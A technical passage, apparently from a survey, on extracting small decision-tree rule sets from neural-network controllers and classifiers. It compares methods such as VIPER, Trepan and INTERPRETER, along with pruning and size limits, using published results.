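The always-left policy's only mistake is walking past the door. The always-right policy disagrees with the oracle at every position from 0 to 8, but only the step from 8 to 9 causes a loss, of 0.5. After any earlier step, the oracle could still turn round and reach the door in time.

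The example is a good argument for counting lost value instead of errors, but it doesn't quite justify VIPER's own weight. The comparison uses the value lost by the action each policy takes, while the weight uses the worst action. In the original example, trying to go down where there is no door ends the run with no reward, so the worst action is worth 0 at every position from −8 to 8, and all these positions get the same weight of 30. With those weights, the always-left policy would still look better. Leaving impossible actions out of the minimum solves the problem in this corridor.

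### How large the trees have to be

The main size comparison uses the Atari version of Pong. The return is points won minus points lost over 21 rounds. The oracle, a deep Q-network that takes the screen as input, scores the maximum of 21. The tree instead takes seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. Bastani and colleagues grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest one that reached a given return. A tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves, and each leaf corresponds to one rule.

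| Return | VIPER: nodes | VIPER: rules | DAgger: nodes | DAgger: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 16 | 127 | 64 |
| 20 | 127 | 64 | 3,459 | 1,730 |
| 21 | 769 | 385 | 7,967 | 3,984 |

Both algorithms collect states with the tree in control, so the difference between them probably comes from the weights. DAgger needs 4 times as many rules as VIPER to match the opponent's score, 27 times as many for a return of 20, and 10 times as many for a perfect score. VIPER itself needs six times as many rules for a return of 21 as for 20. The paths in a tree with 385 leaves contain at least 8.6 tests on average. Nobody could keep that many rules in mind, but 16 are enough to match the opponent's score.

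On a cart-pole task in which the cart also has to move to the right, a tree with three nodes (one condition and two rules) achieved the full return of 200. The active-sampling trees had more nodes and lower returns, but they came from a different oracle and a task without the movement to the right, so the difference can't be attributed to VIPER alone. Bastani and colleagues also tried fitted Q-iteration, which learns tree policies by trial and error without an oracle, but it reached only 104.3 after 200,000 runs.

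On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous actions, the extracted regression tree achieved a return of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, or 4,879 rules. Each leaf returns one fixed action, so a tree needs many leaves to follow movements that vary smoothly, however the states are weighted.

### Several trees at once

Some systems have several controllers that act at the same time, such as the traffic lights along a road. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to such systems in two ways. The simpler algorithm, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time while the oracles control all the other agents. Each tree therefore adapts to partners as good as the oracles, but in use its partners are also trees, and their mistakes lead to states that were not in its training data.

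The second algorithm, MAVIPER, collects states with all the trees in control. For each agent, it weights a state by the value that the agent's worst action would lose, averaged over what the other agents might do. It also grows the trees together, adding one level to each in turn. Before it chooses a split, it fits temporary trees to predict what the other agents' finished trees will do in each state. It then drops the states where too few agents would act correctly, because one agent's correct action helps little when the others act incorrectly.

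The clearest benefit appeared in a game where two defenders must cover two targets, only one of which is real, against an adversary that doesn't know which. With trees of depth 4 and a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 33% for IVIPER's and 24% for trees fitted only to the oracles' runs. MAVIPER may have done better because each of its defenders relied mostly on a different target's position, whereas both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on the real target's. For the adversary, trees fitted only to the oracle's runs did about as well as either algorithm, so a simple enough task may not need these algorithms.

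Growing trees jointly is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, which matches MAVIPER's performance in a fraction of the running time. It gives each state one weight for the whole team, equal to the team's average value when every agent follows its oracle minus the value of the team's worst joint action. The trees then share one reweighted set of states, and each can grow separately with an ordinary tree algorithm. HYDRAVIPER also saves some of its runs for later rounds, when the trees visit states closer to those the final trees will visit.

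MoËT divides the states into regions with a gating function and fits a tree to each. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a variant that uses one tree at a time has higher fidelity and reward than VIPER. Milani and colleagues considered the difference too small to justify the more complicated structure. A reader of the rules would also have to understand the gating function, whose boundaries combine several variables.

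### Weighting by frequency and value lost

VIPER has to sample states to estimate how often each one occurs. If the states are few enough to list, an engineer can compute these frequencies instead. Garrido-Merchán does so for a game with two rooms, a key and a door, which has 16,944 reachable states. The oracle labels all of them, so the extracted policy never reaches an unlabeled state. This policy is an ordered list of logical rules, not a tree, but the calculation of lost return applies to any policy.

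Fidelity alone guarantees little about a policy's return. If rewards lie between −R and R and the discount factor is γ, a policy that disagrees with the oracle on a share ε of the oracle's states loses at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 this is 20,000Rε, while no policy can lose more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only when fidelity exceeds 99%. Garrido-Merchán's alternative sums the value lost at the states where the two policies disagree. Over 15 repetitions, it was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

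Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, applies the same idea to small trees. The system is a queue of requests to a provider of language models, and the controller decides which model serves each of three classes of customer as demand changes. Weaker models answer faster, but dissatisfied customers ask again and add to the queue. The oracle is a dynamic program, which works backwards from the end of the day to find the cheapest action at each hour and for each combination of queue lengths on a grid. Sanabria fits one tree per class with CART, and gives the aim as minimising

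the sum over all states of (how often the state occurs) × (extra cost of the tree's action)

The second factor is the cost of the action the tree actually takes, which avoids the weakness of VIPER's worst-case weight. Sanabria doesn't explain how CART, which chooses splits by impurity, minimises this sum. The description of the fitting step mentions only weights for how often states occur.

Each tree has a depth of three and so at most eight rules. Sanabria tested the trees in closed loop on five simulated providers, using model speeds and prices from public benchmarks and assumed customer behaviour. For the simulated Anthropic and OpenAI, the trees cost 0.48% and 0.23% more than the dynamic program. For Google they cost 3.70% less, $8.87 million a day against $9.21 million. A tree can cost less than its oracle, the dynamic program, because that program is approximate, and Sanabria suggests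 that the tree smooths out some of the program's errors. Costs were the same for the other two providers, but these are weak tests because the best decision for them stays the same all day.

The frequencies come from the solved policy, not from runs of the tree, so this weighting does not correct for drift. If the tree let the queue grow beyond its usual length, it would reach states that had almost no influence on its rules. The closed-loop costs show that this did little harm with these demand patterns. A sharper surge in demand could still push the queue into those states. One more round of VIPER's line 4, with the tree in control, would add them to the record.

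## How extraction differs from conventional tree induction

Extraction can use exactly the same tree-growing algorithm as conventional tree induction. VIPER, for example, grows its trees with plain CART. But access to an oracle changes what goes into the algorithm and what counts as a good result:

| | Conventional tree induction | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Recorded outcomes | The oracle's answers |
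| Examples at a deep node | Whatever remains of a fixed table | As many as the oracle can label |
| Order of growth | Usually branch by branch, then pruning | Often the most promising leaf first |
| What counts as an error | A wrong prediction of the outcome | A disagreement with the oracle, sometimes weighted by the value lost |
| End of growth | Too few examples left to split | A size limit, or enough unanimous answers |

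### Labels without noise

Conventional tree induction learns from recorded outcomes, which contain exceptions. Suppose 100 patients are alike in everything that matters for a disease, and 80 of them have it. No tree can reliably identify the other 20, but C4.5 may keep splitting the group on irrelevant variables, such as the day of the appointment, that happen to separate a few of them. A neural network that has learned the general pattern classifies all 100 as ill. A tree grown from the network's outputs doesn't need to split this group further, so it stays smaller.

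If an oracle always gives the same answer for the same state, further splits could in principle separate the "on" and "off" states in a mixed leaf. But the tree copies the oracle's mistakes along with its correct answers, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

### Ten states at the bottom of the tree

If 10,000 logged states split evenly at every level, each of the 1,024 nodes after ten levels has about ten states, which is too few to choose a condition reliably. Suppose five of the ten states are "on" and five are "off". A continuous variable unrelated to the action has a 1 in 126 chance of separating them perfectly. With 30 such variables, the chance that at least one does so is about 21%. With 20 evenly divided states instead of ten, that chance is about 0.03%.

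An oracle can label another 990 states at each of these nodes, which takes about a million queries for the whole level. But a tree with 1,024 leaves is no use to a reader. After three levels, each of the eight nodes still has 1,250 logged states, so someone with a large log who wants a short rule set gains much less from the extra examples.

More examples also make the tree more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from their diabetes forest and counted how often two trees had the same variable and threshold at the same position. The share was 52% with 2,000 samples and 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, which also query the oracle but get few usable samples at deep nodes, the share rose only from 22% to 25%.

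### Stopping early or pruning later

CART and C4.5 grow an oversized tree and then prune it, so the order of growth hardly matters. Craven explains that they don't stop when no split looks worthwhile because a split that achieves nothing by itself can make the next one very useful. For example, a corridor light with a switch at each end might be on only when one switch is up and the other is down. Splitting on either switch leaves two groups that are each half on and half off, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting those groups on the other switch then separates the labels perfectly.

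Trepan stops early despite this risk, because a tree that exceeds the user's limit is useless however well it fits. Craven saw no sign of the problem in practice, perhaps because m-of-n conditions test several variables at once.

Pruning also has a different purpose in extraction. C4.5 prunes branches that probably fit noise in a small sample. If an oracle has labelled 1,000 states at every node, few branches fit noise, so the main reason to remove one is to keep the rules short.

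*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes an algorithm that adds conditions to a tree only where the oracle contradicts it. The oracle is a language model that reads a system's status reports and chooses how to respond. Rules start short, and when the model's answer to a new report contradicts the rule that covers it, the algorithm splits that rule at the first feature on which the old and new reports differ. A rule replaces the model only after the model's answers have confirmed it in more than one episode, and reports on a path where contradictions keep occurring always go back to the model. Conventional tree induction has no oracle to fall back on when a rule is unconfirmed or repeatedly contradicted.

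### Trepan against C4.5 and ID2-of-3

Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, another conventional algorithm, which uses m-of-n conditions like Trepan's. They used four classification tasks, none of which involves a controller:

- diagnosing heart disease (303 patients)
- recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences)
- recognising DNA that codes for proteins (20,000 examples)
- predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (435 members)

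Craven and Shavlik divided each data set into ten parts (four for protein coding) and tested on each part in turn after training on the rest. Trepan could use up to 15 internal nodes. The other two algorithms had no such limit, but Craven and Shavlik pruned those algorithms' trees and chose the amount of pruning by cross-validation.

| Data set | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Network accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
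|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 92.2% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the other trees on all four data sets, and the differences were statistically significant everywhere except on promoters. They also had the fewest internal nodes. The next table gives the number of internal nodes, followed in brackets by the number of symbols, meaning the terms in all the conditions together:

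| Data set | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 (17.5) | 15.7 (48.8) | 11.8 (20.8) |
| Promoters | 11.2 (11.2) | 12.6 (47.5) | 9.2 (23.8) |
| Protein coding | 155.0 (155.0) | 66.0 (455.3) | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Voting | 20.1 (20.1) | 19.2 (77.3) | 11.2 (20.8) |

Trepan's trees give a reader clearly less to read than C4.5's only on the protein-coding data set. On the other three, they have fewer nodes but slightly or considerably more symbols.

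Fidelity counts every disagreement between the tree and the network as an error, even when the tree is right. Each of these tasks has two labels, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. On promoters, they disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples, but the tree was only 3 percentage points less accurate. The network alone was therefore right on 8.65% of the examples and the tree alone on 5.65%, which means the tree was right in more than a third of the disagreements.

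Zhou recommends choosing the goal first, then ignoring fidelity if the goal is an accurate, readable classifier and ignoring accuracy if it is to understand the network. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable for understanding it, because they don't describe how it works. The same choice arises with controllers. Sanabria's trees for the simulated Google achieve a lower cost than the dynamic program they came from, so they are a good replacement for it but a misleading explanation wherever they improve on its decisions.

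### How much of the gain comes from the oracle

Trepan differs from C4.5 in its labels, generated examples, m-of-n conditions and size limit, so comparing the two can't show which of these made Trepan's trees more accurate. The m-of-n conditions alone are unlikely to be the reason, because ID2-of-3 also uses them and was more accurate than C4.5 on two data sets but less accurate on the other two.

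The comparison also does not show that the oracle made the trees smaller. Craven and Shavlik limited Trepan's trees to 15 nodes but did not test C4.5 or ID2-of-3 under that limit. Part of the difference also came from a weak baseline, ID2-of-3. Craven later improved it, mainly by adding the significance test that Trepan applies to new terms. On the voting data, its trees shrank from 19.2 nodes and 77.3 terms to 7.1 nodes and 14.5 terms, which made them smaller than Trepan's trees in the same experiments (11.5 nodes and 29.7 terms).

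Trepan's accuracy advantage held up better against the improved baseline. It scored 83.2% against 76.2% on heart disease and 93.1% against 91.9% on protein coding, but its leads on promoters and voting were not statistically significant. On a task about word stress in English, the improved ID2-of-3 was more accurate, at 85.3% against 83.9%, using 137 nodes to Trepan's 26. Craven attributes Trepan's lower accuracy there largely to its size limit. Craven chose all six data sets because networks do better than conventional trees on them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often extraction would help on an arbitrary task.

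Another possible explanation is that the network simply identifies the useful variables. Craven tested this on the exchange-rate network, which had kept only 20 of its 69 inputs after training. Giving C4.5 just those 20 inputs raised its accuracy from 52.8% to 54.6%, still below Trepan's 60.6%. With the same inputs, the improved ID2-of-3 fell from 59.3% to 57.4%. However, the test covered only 216 days, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

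The cleanest control would be to train C4.5 twice on the same examples, once with the recorded labels and once with the network's. If the second tree matched Trepan's accuracy, the labels would be enough to explain the gain. Craven tested a version of Trepan without generated examples, which is close to this second tree, but it keeps the m-of-n conditions, and Craven reported only its fidelity. On protein coding and voting, its fidelity was about the same as the full algorithm's, so the generated examples probably contributed little to the accuracy gains there. On heart disease, where Trepan's advantage was largest, removing the generated examples lowered fidelity. The sizes of the training sets are consistent with this, since after four even levels of splitting, a node has about 940 protein-coding examples but only 17 heart patients.

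Later studies better isolate the effect of the labels. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) trained the same kind of tree twice on images of handwritten digits. The tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy with the true labels and 96.76% with a mixture of true labels and a network's predictions. The network scored 99.21%, so the mixed labels closed about half the gap between the tree and the network. But a soft tree sends each image down both branches with different probabilities, so its paths are not if-then rules.

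*Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) comes closer to ordinary rules. It trains trees on a teacher model's soft labels, which give a probability for each class, such as "80% ill, 20% healthy". With forests as teachers, these trees were more accurate than ordinary decision trees on all ten data sets, significantly so on seven, and had fewer nodes on nine. These results are consistent with the teacher's labels removing noise. However, soft labels require adapted rules for splitting and stopping, which may explain some of the reduction in size.

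Adding generated examples, by contrast, seems to make the extracted model larger. Domingos (1998) used bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Domingos then used this ensemble to label a large number of generated examples, added them to the original data, and ran C4.5's rule learner on the combined set. Averaged over 26 data sets, the new rule sets kept 60% of bagging's accuracy gain but were typically two to six times as complex as those learned from the original data alone. Generating fewer examples gave simpler but less accurate rules. With more examples, a tree with no size limit follows the oracle's boundaries in finer detail.

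Two other methods improve accuracy but don't separate the causes as well. Zhou and Jiang (2004), in *NeC4.5*, relabelled the training data with an ensemble of networks, added generated examples and grew a C4.5 tree from the result. This tree could be more accurate than one grown from the original data. Johansson, Sönströd and Löfström (2010), in *Oracle Coached Decision Trees and Lists*, had the oracle label the actual inputs for which users needed predictions. This improved accuracy significantly on 26 data sets and avoids impossible examples, but it only works if those inputs are available before training. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) considered earlier evaluations of such methods on small data sets often inconclusive, and noted that nobody had compared the methods with one another.

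The more recent *MotherTree* (2026) uses a similar control as a baseline. It trains CART on the original data mixed with labels from TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. Each of these labels is drawn at random according to TabPFN's predicted probabilities. If TabPFN gives "ill" a probability of 80%, about a fifth of such patients get the label "healthy", which restores some of the noise that always using the oracle's most likely label would remove.

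*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that the benefit of a teacher's labels depends on the amount of data. It compared networks trained on a teacher's soft labels with identical networks trained on the original labels. The soft labels gave better results whenever the student had only part of the teacher's data, and the advantage grew as that part shrank. Craven and Shavlik's trees learned from the same examples as their networks, so the trees' gain must have another source. Plausibly, the networks suited these tasks better than trees did, and the trees gained some of that advantage by learning from the networks' labels.

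### Logged states and queried states

When the black box is a controller, plain CART often trains on the same labels as an extraction algorithm, because a log of the controller's own runs already records its action in each state visited. Any remaining advantage of extraction comes from querying the controller in new states.

Bastani and colleagues measured this advantage on two more control tasks, each with 100 logged states. In mountain car, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, extra queries raised fidelity from 78.6% to 81.3%. In pendulum, where the action is a continuous force, extra queries reduced the mean squared error of the tree's actions from 1.66 to 0.56. These figures don't measure return, which differed far more than fidelity did on cart-pole. With logs of 10,000 states instead of 100, the gaps in fidelity would probably be smaller, but a longer log of the controller's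 own runs would still contain few recoveries from mistakes.

The labels in a log of human operation also differ from those of a deterministic oracle. They can be noisy, because two operators may act differently in the same state, and the operators' skill limits what the tree can learn. Asking a human expert about new states can still help a great deal, as it did in the kart game that Ross and colleagues used.

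A tree fitted to operators' logs and one extracted from a black box have to be compared on closed-loop performance. Comparing them on fidelity to the black box would favour the extracted tree, because only that tree was trained to predict the black box's actions.

### When to learn from the data instead

Sometimes there is no oracle to query, as when a building has years of recorded temperatures and valve positions from a controller that the owner has since replaced. The engineer can fit CART to those records but can't find out what the old controller would have done in an unrecorded state, and so can't add examples to nodes that have few.

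An oracle can also be too inaccurate to be worth copying. Zhou advises using another learning method if a network is not more accurate than the alternatives. Bastani and colleagues tried to explain a forest that predicted diabetes with an F1 score of only 0.24 against the patients' actual outcomes. Extracting a tree from it may help to find its faults, but someone who wants to predict diabetes has little reason to copy the forest.

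Better oracles produce better students. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) trained ensembles of 300 trees on the predictions of four large models for tables, and the ensembles kept 97–98% of their oracle's score whichever model served as the oracle. A single small tree cannot match its oracle nearly as closely, so some of the difference between a good oracle and an excellent one may be lost.

Conventional trees are also harder to beat than the Trepan results suggest. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) compares seven rule learners on ten classification data sets. Two conventional tree learners, C4.5 and CART, had the highest average accuracies, 83.6% and 81.8%. The best of the newer methods, which learns its rules by gradient descent, averaged 81.1%. For control tasks without a good oracle, an engineer may also be able to search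 directly for a tree that performs well on the task.

Finally, conventional induction is appropriate when the question is about the data rather than the model. A doctor who wants to know which patients develop diabetes should fit a tree to recorded diagnoses, because a tree extracted from a network describes what the network predicts. Similarly, rules extracted from a heating controller show when the controller turns the heating on, but an engineer needs recorded temperatures to find out how quickly the house then warms up.

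## Limiting the number and length of rules

An oracle labels as many states as an engineer sends it, so an extracted tree rarely stops growing for lack of data. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that, without a size limit, a tree that represents a policy grows until all the states in each leaf share one action. Such a tree reproduces every training label but may be far too long to read. Ramon and colleagues warn that extraction from models of text or online behaviour, which have thousands of input variables, can produce hundreds or even thousands of rules. The user therefore has to set a limit, and the choice of limit affects the number and shape of the rules.

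### Depth limits and leaf limits

Limiting a tree's depth to d limits each rule to d conditions and the tree to 2^d rules, since each extra level can double the number of leaves. The scikit-learn manual suggests starting at depth 3, which allows at most eight rules, and then going deeper. The limit applies to every path, so a region of states that needs six tests can't have them at depth 5, even if the rest of the tree is very small.

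A limit of L leaves caps the number of rules at L, but a single rule can still have up to L − 1 conditions. With 32 leaves, the most balanced tree has five conditions in every rule, or 160 in total. The most lopsided tree has one leaf at each level and two at the bottom, so its rules have 1 to 31 conditions, or 527 in total.

Merging tests of the same variable shortens many of these rules, because a rule needs at most a lower and an upper bound for each variable, however often the path tests it. Cart-pole has four variables, so a path with 31 tests becomes a rule with at most eight conditions. A rule for a building with 30 sensors could have up to 60 conditions, so this limit doesn't help much there.

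A lopsided tree can also be quick to use. If half of the remaining states reach a leaf at each test, the average state goes through fewer than two tests, even though the whole tree is long. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures the effort of following one decision separately from the effort of reading the whole policy, using about 40,000 extracted policies. The proxy for the first is the time a policy takes to choose one action, and the proxy for the second is the size of the program in bytes. The researchers first had to rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step Python, because the library versions of small and large models gave almost the same measurements.

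A depth limit mainly controls the effort of following one decision, and a leaf limit controls the effort of reading the whole set. An engineer can set both. For example, a depth limit of 4 and a leaf limit of 10 produce at most 10 rules, each with at most 4 conditions.

### Limits on examples and impurity

A minimum number of states per leaf indirectly limits the number of rules. If the table holds 10,000 states and each leaf needs at least 500, the tree has at most 20 rules. But DAgger adds states in every round, and once the table holds 20,000, the same minimum allows 40 rules. Scikit-learn also accepts the minimum as a share of the states, and a minimum of 5% allows at most 20 rules regardless of the table's size.

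A minimum number of states per leaf can block the most important rules. In the earlier attic pipe example, only 20 of 1,000 states had a freezing pipe, so a minimum of 50 would prevent a separate rule for them. VIPER's resampling avoids this because those states then make up about two thirds of the table. If an engineer instead passes the weights directly to CART, scikit-learn's ordinary minimums still count states regardless of weight. A different setting requires each leaf to hold a minimum share of the total weight.

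An impurity threshold stops growth at any node that is pure enough. With a threshold of 0.1 in the 100-state heating tree, CART does not split the cold-house leaf, which has an impurity of 0.077, despite its two errors. The warm-house group has an impurity of 0.365, so CART splits it on outdoor temperature. The 39 frost-free states then have an impurity of 0.097 and stay together, but the 11 frosty ones have an impurity of 0.165, so CART splits them again to correct a single error. Impurity depends on proportions within a group, so the threshold ignores the group's size, and the user can't tell in advance how many rules will result.

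### How the order of growth changes the rules

Under a depth limit, CART ends with the same tree whichever branch it grows first. Under a leaf limit, the first branches can use up the allowance. Suppose a heating controller's table holds 1,000 states and the user allows four leaves, which means three splits. The first split, on indoor temperature, leaves 20 errors in the cold group on the left and 120 in the warm group on the right. Each group could use two more splits:

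| Group | Errors now | After one more split | After two more splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold house | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Warm house | 120 | 30 | 10 |

Depth-first growth finishes the left-hand branch before it moves on, so it uses both remaining splits on the cold group. The resulting tree has three rules for a cold house and one for a warm house, with 120 errors and a fidelity of 88%. Best-first growth, which Trepan uses, uses both splits on the warm group. That tree has one rule for a cold house and three for a warm house, with 30 errors and a fidelity of 97%. With six leaves, both methods would make all five splits and produce the same tree.

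### Charging for each rule

Cost-complexity pruning, which belongs to the original CART method, looks for the subtree of a fully grown tree that minimises

R(T) + α|T|

Here R(T) is the error of tree T, |T| is its number of leaves, and α is the penalty for each leaf. If R(T) is the share of states on which the tree disagrees with the oracle, then with α = 0.01 each extra rule has to add at least one percentage point of fidelity.

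Consider a branch with four leaves that errs on 2% of all states. A single leaf in its place would err on 5%. Collapsing the branch adds 0.03 to the error and saves three leaves, so the two options cost the same when

α = (0.05 − 0.02) / 3 = 0.01

The algorithm cuts the branch when α reaches this break-even value. It computes the value for every internal node, collapses the node with the lowest one, and recomputes the rest. It stops when every remaining value is above the user's α.

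In the three-leaf heating tree, the warm-house branch errs on 3% of all states, which would rise to 12% if a single leaf replaced it, so its break-even penalty per leaf is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. The root's is higher, at (0.40 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.175, so pruning collapses the warm-house branch first. The remaining two-leaf tree errs on 14% of states, which raises the root's break-even penalty to 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26.

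| α | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.09 to 0.26 | 2 | 86% |
| Above 0.26 | 1 | 60% |

Scikit-learn uses the weighted impurity of the leaves for R(T) instead of the error rate, so the same α can give a different tree. The difference matters most for splits that change no action. Splitting the cold-house leaf into two leaves that both return "on" lowers the weighted impurity by about 0.006, so pruning keeps the extra rule at any α below that. The split doesn't lower the error rate, so pruning based on errors would remove it at any positive α.

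In conventional tree induction, engineers often choose the α that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. With a consistent oracle and plenty of queries, held-out fidelity may keep rising as the tree grows, and choosing α this way would then produce a tree too large to read. The user therefore has to set α by deciding how much fidelity each additional rule must add.

### A penalty or a hard cap

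A penalty of α per rule sets only a loose upper bound on the number of rules. The pruned tree's error plus penalty can't exceed that of a single leaf, so the tree has at most 1 + R₀/α leaves, where R₀ is the error of the single leaf. For the heating controller, R₀ is 0.40, so α = 0.01 allows up to 41 rules, although the tree above has only three. The same penalty might keep 30 rules for a more complicated controller. Only a hard cap guarantees that the tree stays within the number of rules the user asked for. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues likewise note that rule learners that treat simplicity as a soft preference can still return complex models.

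A cap has the opposite weakness, because a tree may grow to the limit without needing to. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, set a limit of 1,024 leaves for all their tasks. A much smaller tree would have been enough for cart-pole, but the tree kept growing because it was still under the limit. On mountain car, no tree had more than 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048, probably because there were no mixed leaves left to split.

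Pruning also skips some sizes. If the next step replaces the four-leaf branch with a single leaf, a tree with 12 leaves shrinks straight to nine, and no value of α gives 10 or 11. A user with a cap of 10 would take the nine-leaf tree.

Growing a large tree and pruning it until it fits under the cap can work better than stopping growth at the cap, because pruning evaluates all the splits in a branch together. For the corridor light with two switches, the first split achieves nothing by itself, so best-first growth would leave it until last. Pruning would consider the whole four-leaf branch, which corrects every error in its region, and keep it if α is low enough.

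### Simplifying without changing any action

Merging sibling leaves that give the same action removes rules without changing the action for any possible state, including states that nobody recorded. Trepan does this once the tree is complete. Ringer and Tokic, whose main method prunes by testing the effect on return, do it after every pruning step. If a merged leaf gives the same action as its own sibling leaf, the merging continues up the tree.

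CART's splits can leave sibling leaves with the same output, and pruning creates more of them when it removes the one leaf that differed. A leaf limit counts leaves before these siblings are merged, so a tree grown to a limit of 16 may end up with 11 rules. The engineer can then raise the limit and grow the tree again to get 16 rules after merging.

Merging siblings doesn't combine leaves in different branches. The heating tree returns "on" in two places, for a cold house and for a warm house in frost, and these leaves aren't siblings. A program can still express the three rules more briefly:

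- If the indoor temperature is above 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is above 0 °C, then off.
- Otherwise, on.

This is shorter to read, but the number of tests is the same, and "otherwise" covers two quite different situations.

Removing redundant conditions, such as the weaker of two lower bounds on the same variable, also shortens rules without changing any action. Other redundancies depend on how the system works. If the supply pipe is hot exactly when the boiler runs, a rule that tests both needs only one of the two conditions. The shorter rule gives the same actions as long as this relationship holds, but a broken pipe sensor could make it behave differently. C4.5 also deletes conditions, but its deletions can change actions.

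### INTERPRETER and its leaf limit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which limits tree size mainly by capping the number of leaves. It collects states with the tree in control, as DAgger does, and weights them as VIPER does if the oracle supplies action values. In the experiments, each run grew 10 trees, with 10,000 new steps for each tree. INTERPRETER keeps the best tree and prints it as a Python program of if-else statements.

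Two changes to the inputs help keep the programs short. INTERPRETER removes variables that never change, which reduced the inputs for the Atari game Seaquest from 172 to 54. It also lets a condition compare two variables, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball in Pong.

Kohler and colleagues report size in nodes, and a tree with 16 nodes has about eight rules. Programs of that size could outperform the neural networks they came from on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, and on three Atari games. With about 32 rules, they matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. The programs received the positions of objects on the screen, which another program had already identified from the pixels. On simulated robots, INTERPRETER's programs matched the original networks on half-cheetah and swimmer but could not control Walker2d or Hopper.

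The half-cheetah result is surprising because VIPER's tree for that task had 4,879 rules. Ringer and Tokic, who built on INTERPRETER's extraction method, got a return of only 5,023 with up to 1,024 leaves, compared with 8,898 for their network. Conditions that compare two variables may account for some of the difference. On Walker2d, even with a far higher leaf limit, Ringer and Tokic's tree reached a return of 1,815, which is above the 1,500 they count as solving the task but less than half of the network's 3,917.

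INTERPRETER's results also conflict with VIPER's on the value of weighting. In the VIPER experiments on Pong, weighted trees needed far fewer nodes than DAgger's to reach the same return. On the original Atari version of the game, Kohler and colleagues found that both kinds of tree did about equally well on average for a given number of nodes. They offer several possible reasons, including poorly estimated action values, conditions that compare two variables, and the use of a leaf limit instead of VIPER's depth limit. They didn't test these separately, so an engineer can't assume that weighting will reduce the number of rules under a leaf limit.

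A greedy search can miss a better tree within the size limit, as CART did on Tennis. No INTERPRETER program with up to 64 nodes matched the oracle. Kohler and colleagues then extracted two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and added a test that chooses between them. The combination did better than the single 64-node program, even though it is about the same size: two trees of about 16 leaves joined by one test form a single tree of about 32 leaves. CART didn't find that tree, at least not from a table that mixed both sides of the net.

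Short programs are also easier to change. In Seaquest, the reward doesn't encourage the player to bring rescued divers to the surface, and neither the network nor the 32-node program did so reliably as a result. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program that makes the player go up whenever a diver is on board. The share of runs that saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

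Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods and gave INTERPRETER's the highest scores for explainability, interpretability and trust. The participants were specialists, and the other policies included long polynomials, so the ratings don't show how many rules a heating engineer would tolerate.

### Pruning early and pruning late

Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, compared two choices of when to prune on cart-pole, mountain car and acrobot, a task in which a jointed chain has to swing up to a target height. Unlike ordinary rule sets, their models use a separate tree for each action, and each leaf holds a linear formula that predicts that action's value. The policy takes the action with the highest prediction.

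Early pruning does not split a leaf whose formula is already accurate enough. To set the threshold, Green and Sheppard added noise to the oracle's action values until its play got worse. Late pruning starts once the tree is complete. It collects 30,000 new steps, works up from the leaves, and removes a branch if the formula stored at its top predicts the new values better than the leaves below.

For each puzzle, they trained two oracles that played about equally well. One, the robust oracle, tolerated more noise in its action values than the other. The table shows the effect of late pruning alone, with the value before pruning first:

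| Puzzle and oracle | Leaves | Median error in action values | Return | Oracle's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, less robust | 121.2 → 63.8 | 3.30 → 1.20 | 19.4 → 17.3 | 500 |
| Cart-pole, robust | 116.8 → 84.6 | 1.60 → 1.42 | 53.9 → 62.2 | 500 |
| Mountain car, less robust | 196.2 → 153.0 | 140.2 → 130.9 | −200 → −200 | −146.5 |
| Mountain car, robust | 194.6 → 159.8 | 497.2 → 479.5 | −155.1 → −155.5 | −141.3 |
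| Acrobat, less robust | 88.8 → 80.4 | 25.6 → 25.9 | −306.3 → −329.9 | −78.0 |
| Acrobat, robust | 89.8 → 73.4 | 21.2 → 20.7 | −352.1 → −247.0 | −75.0 |

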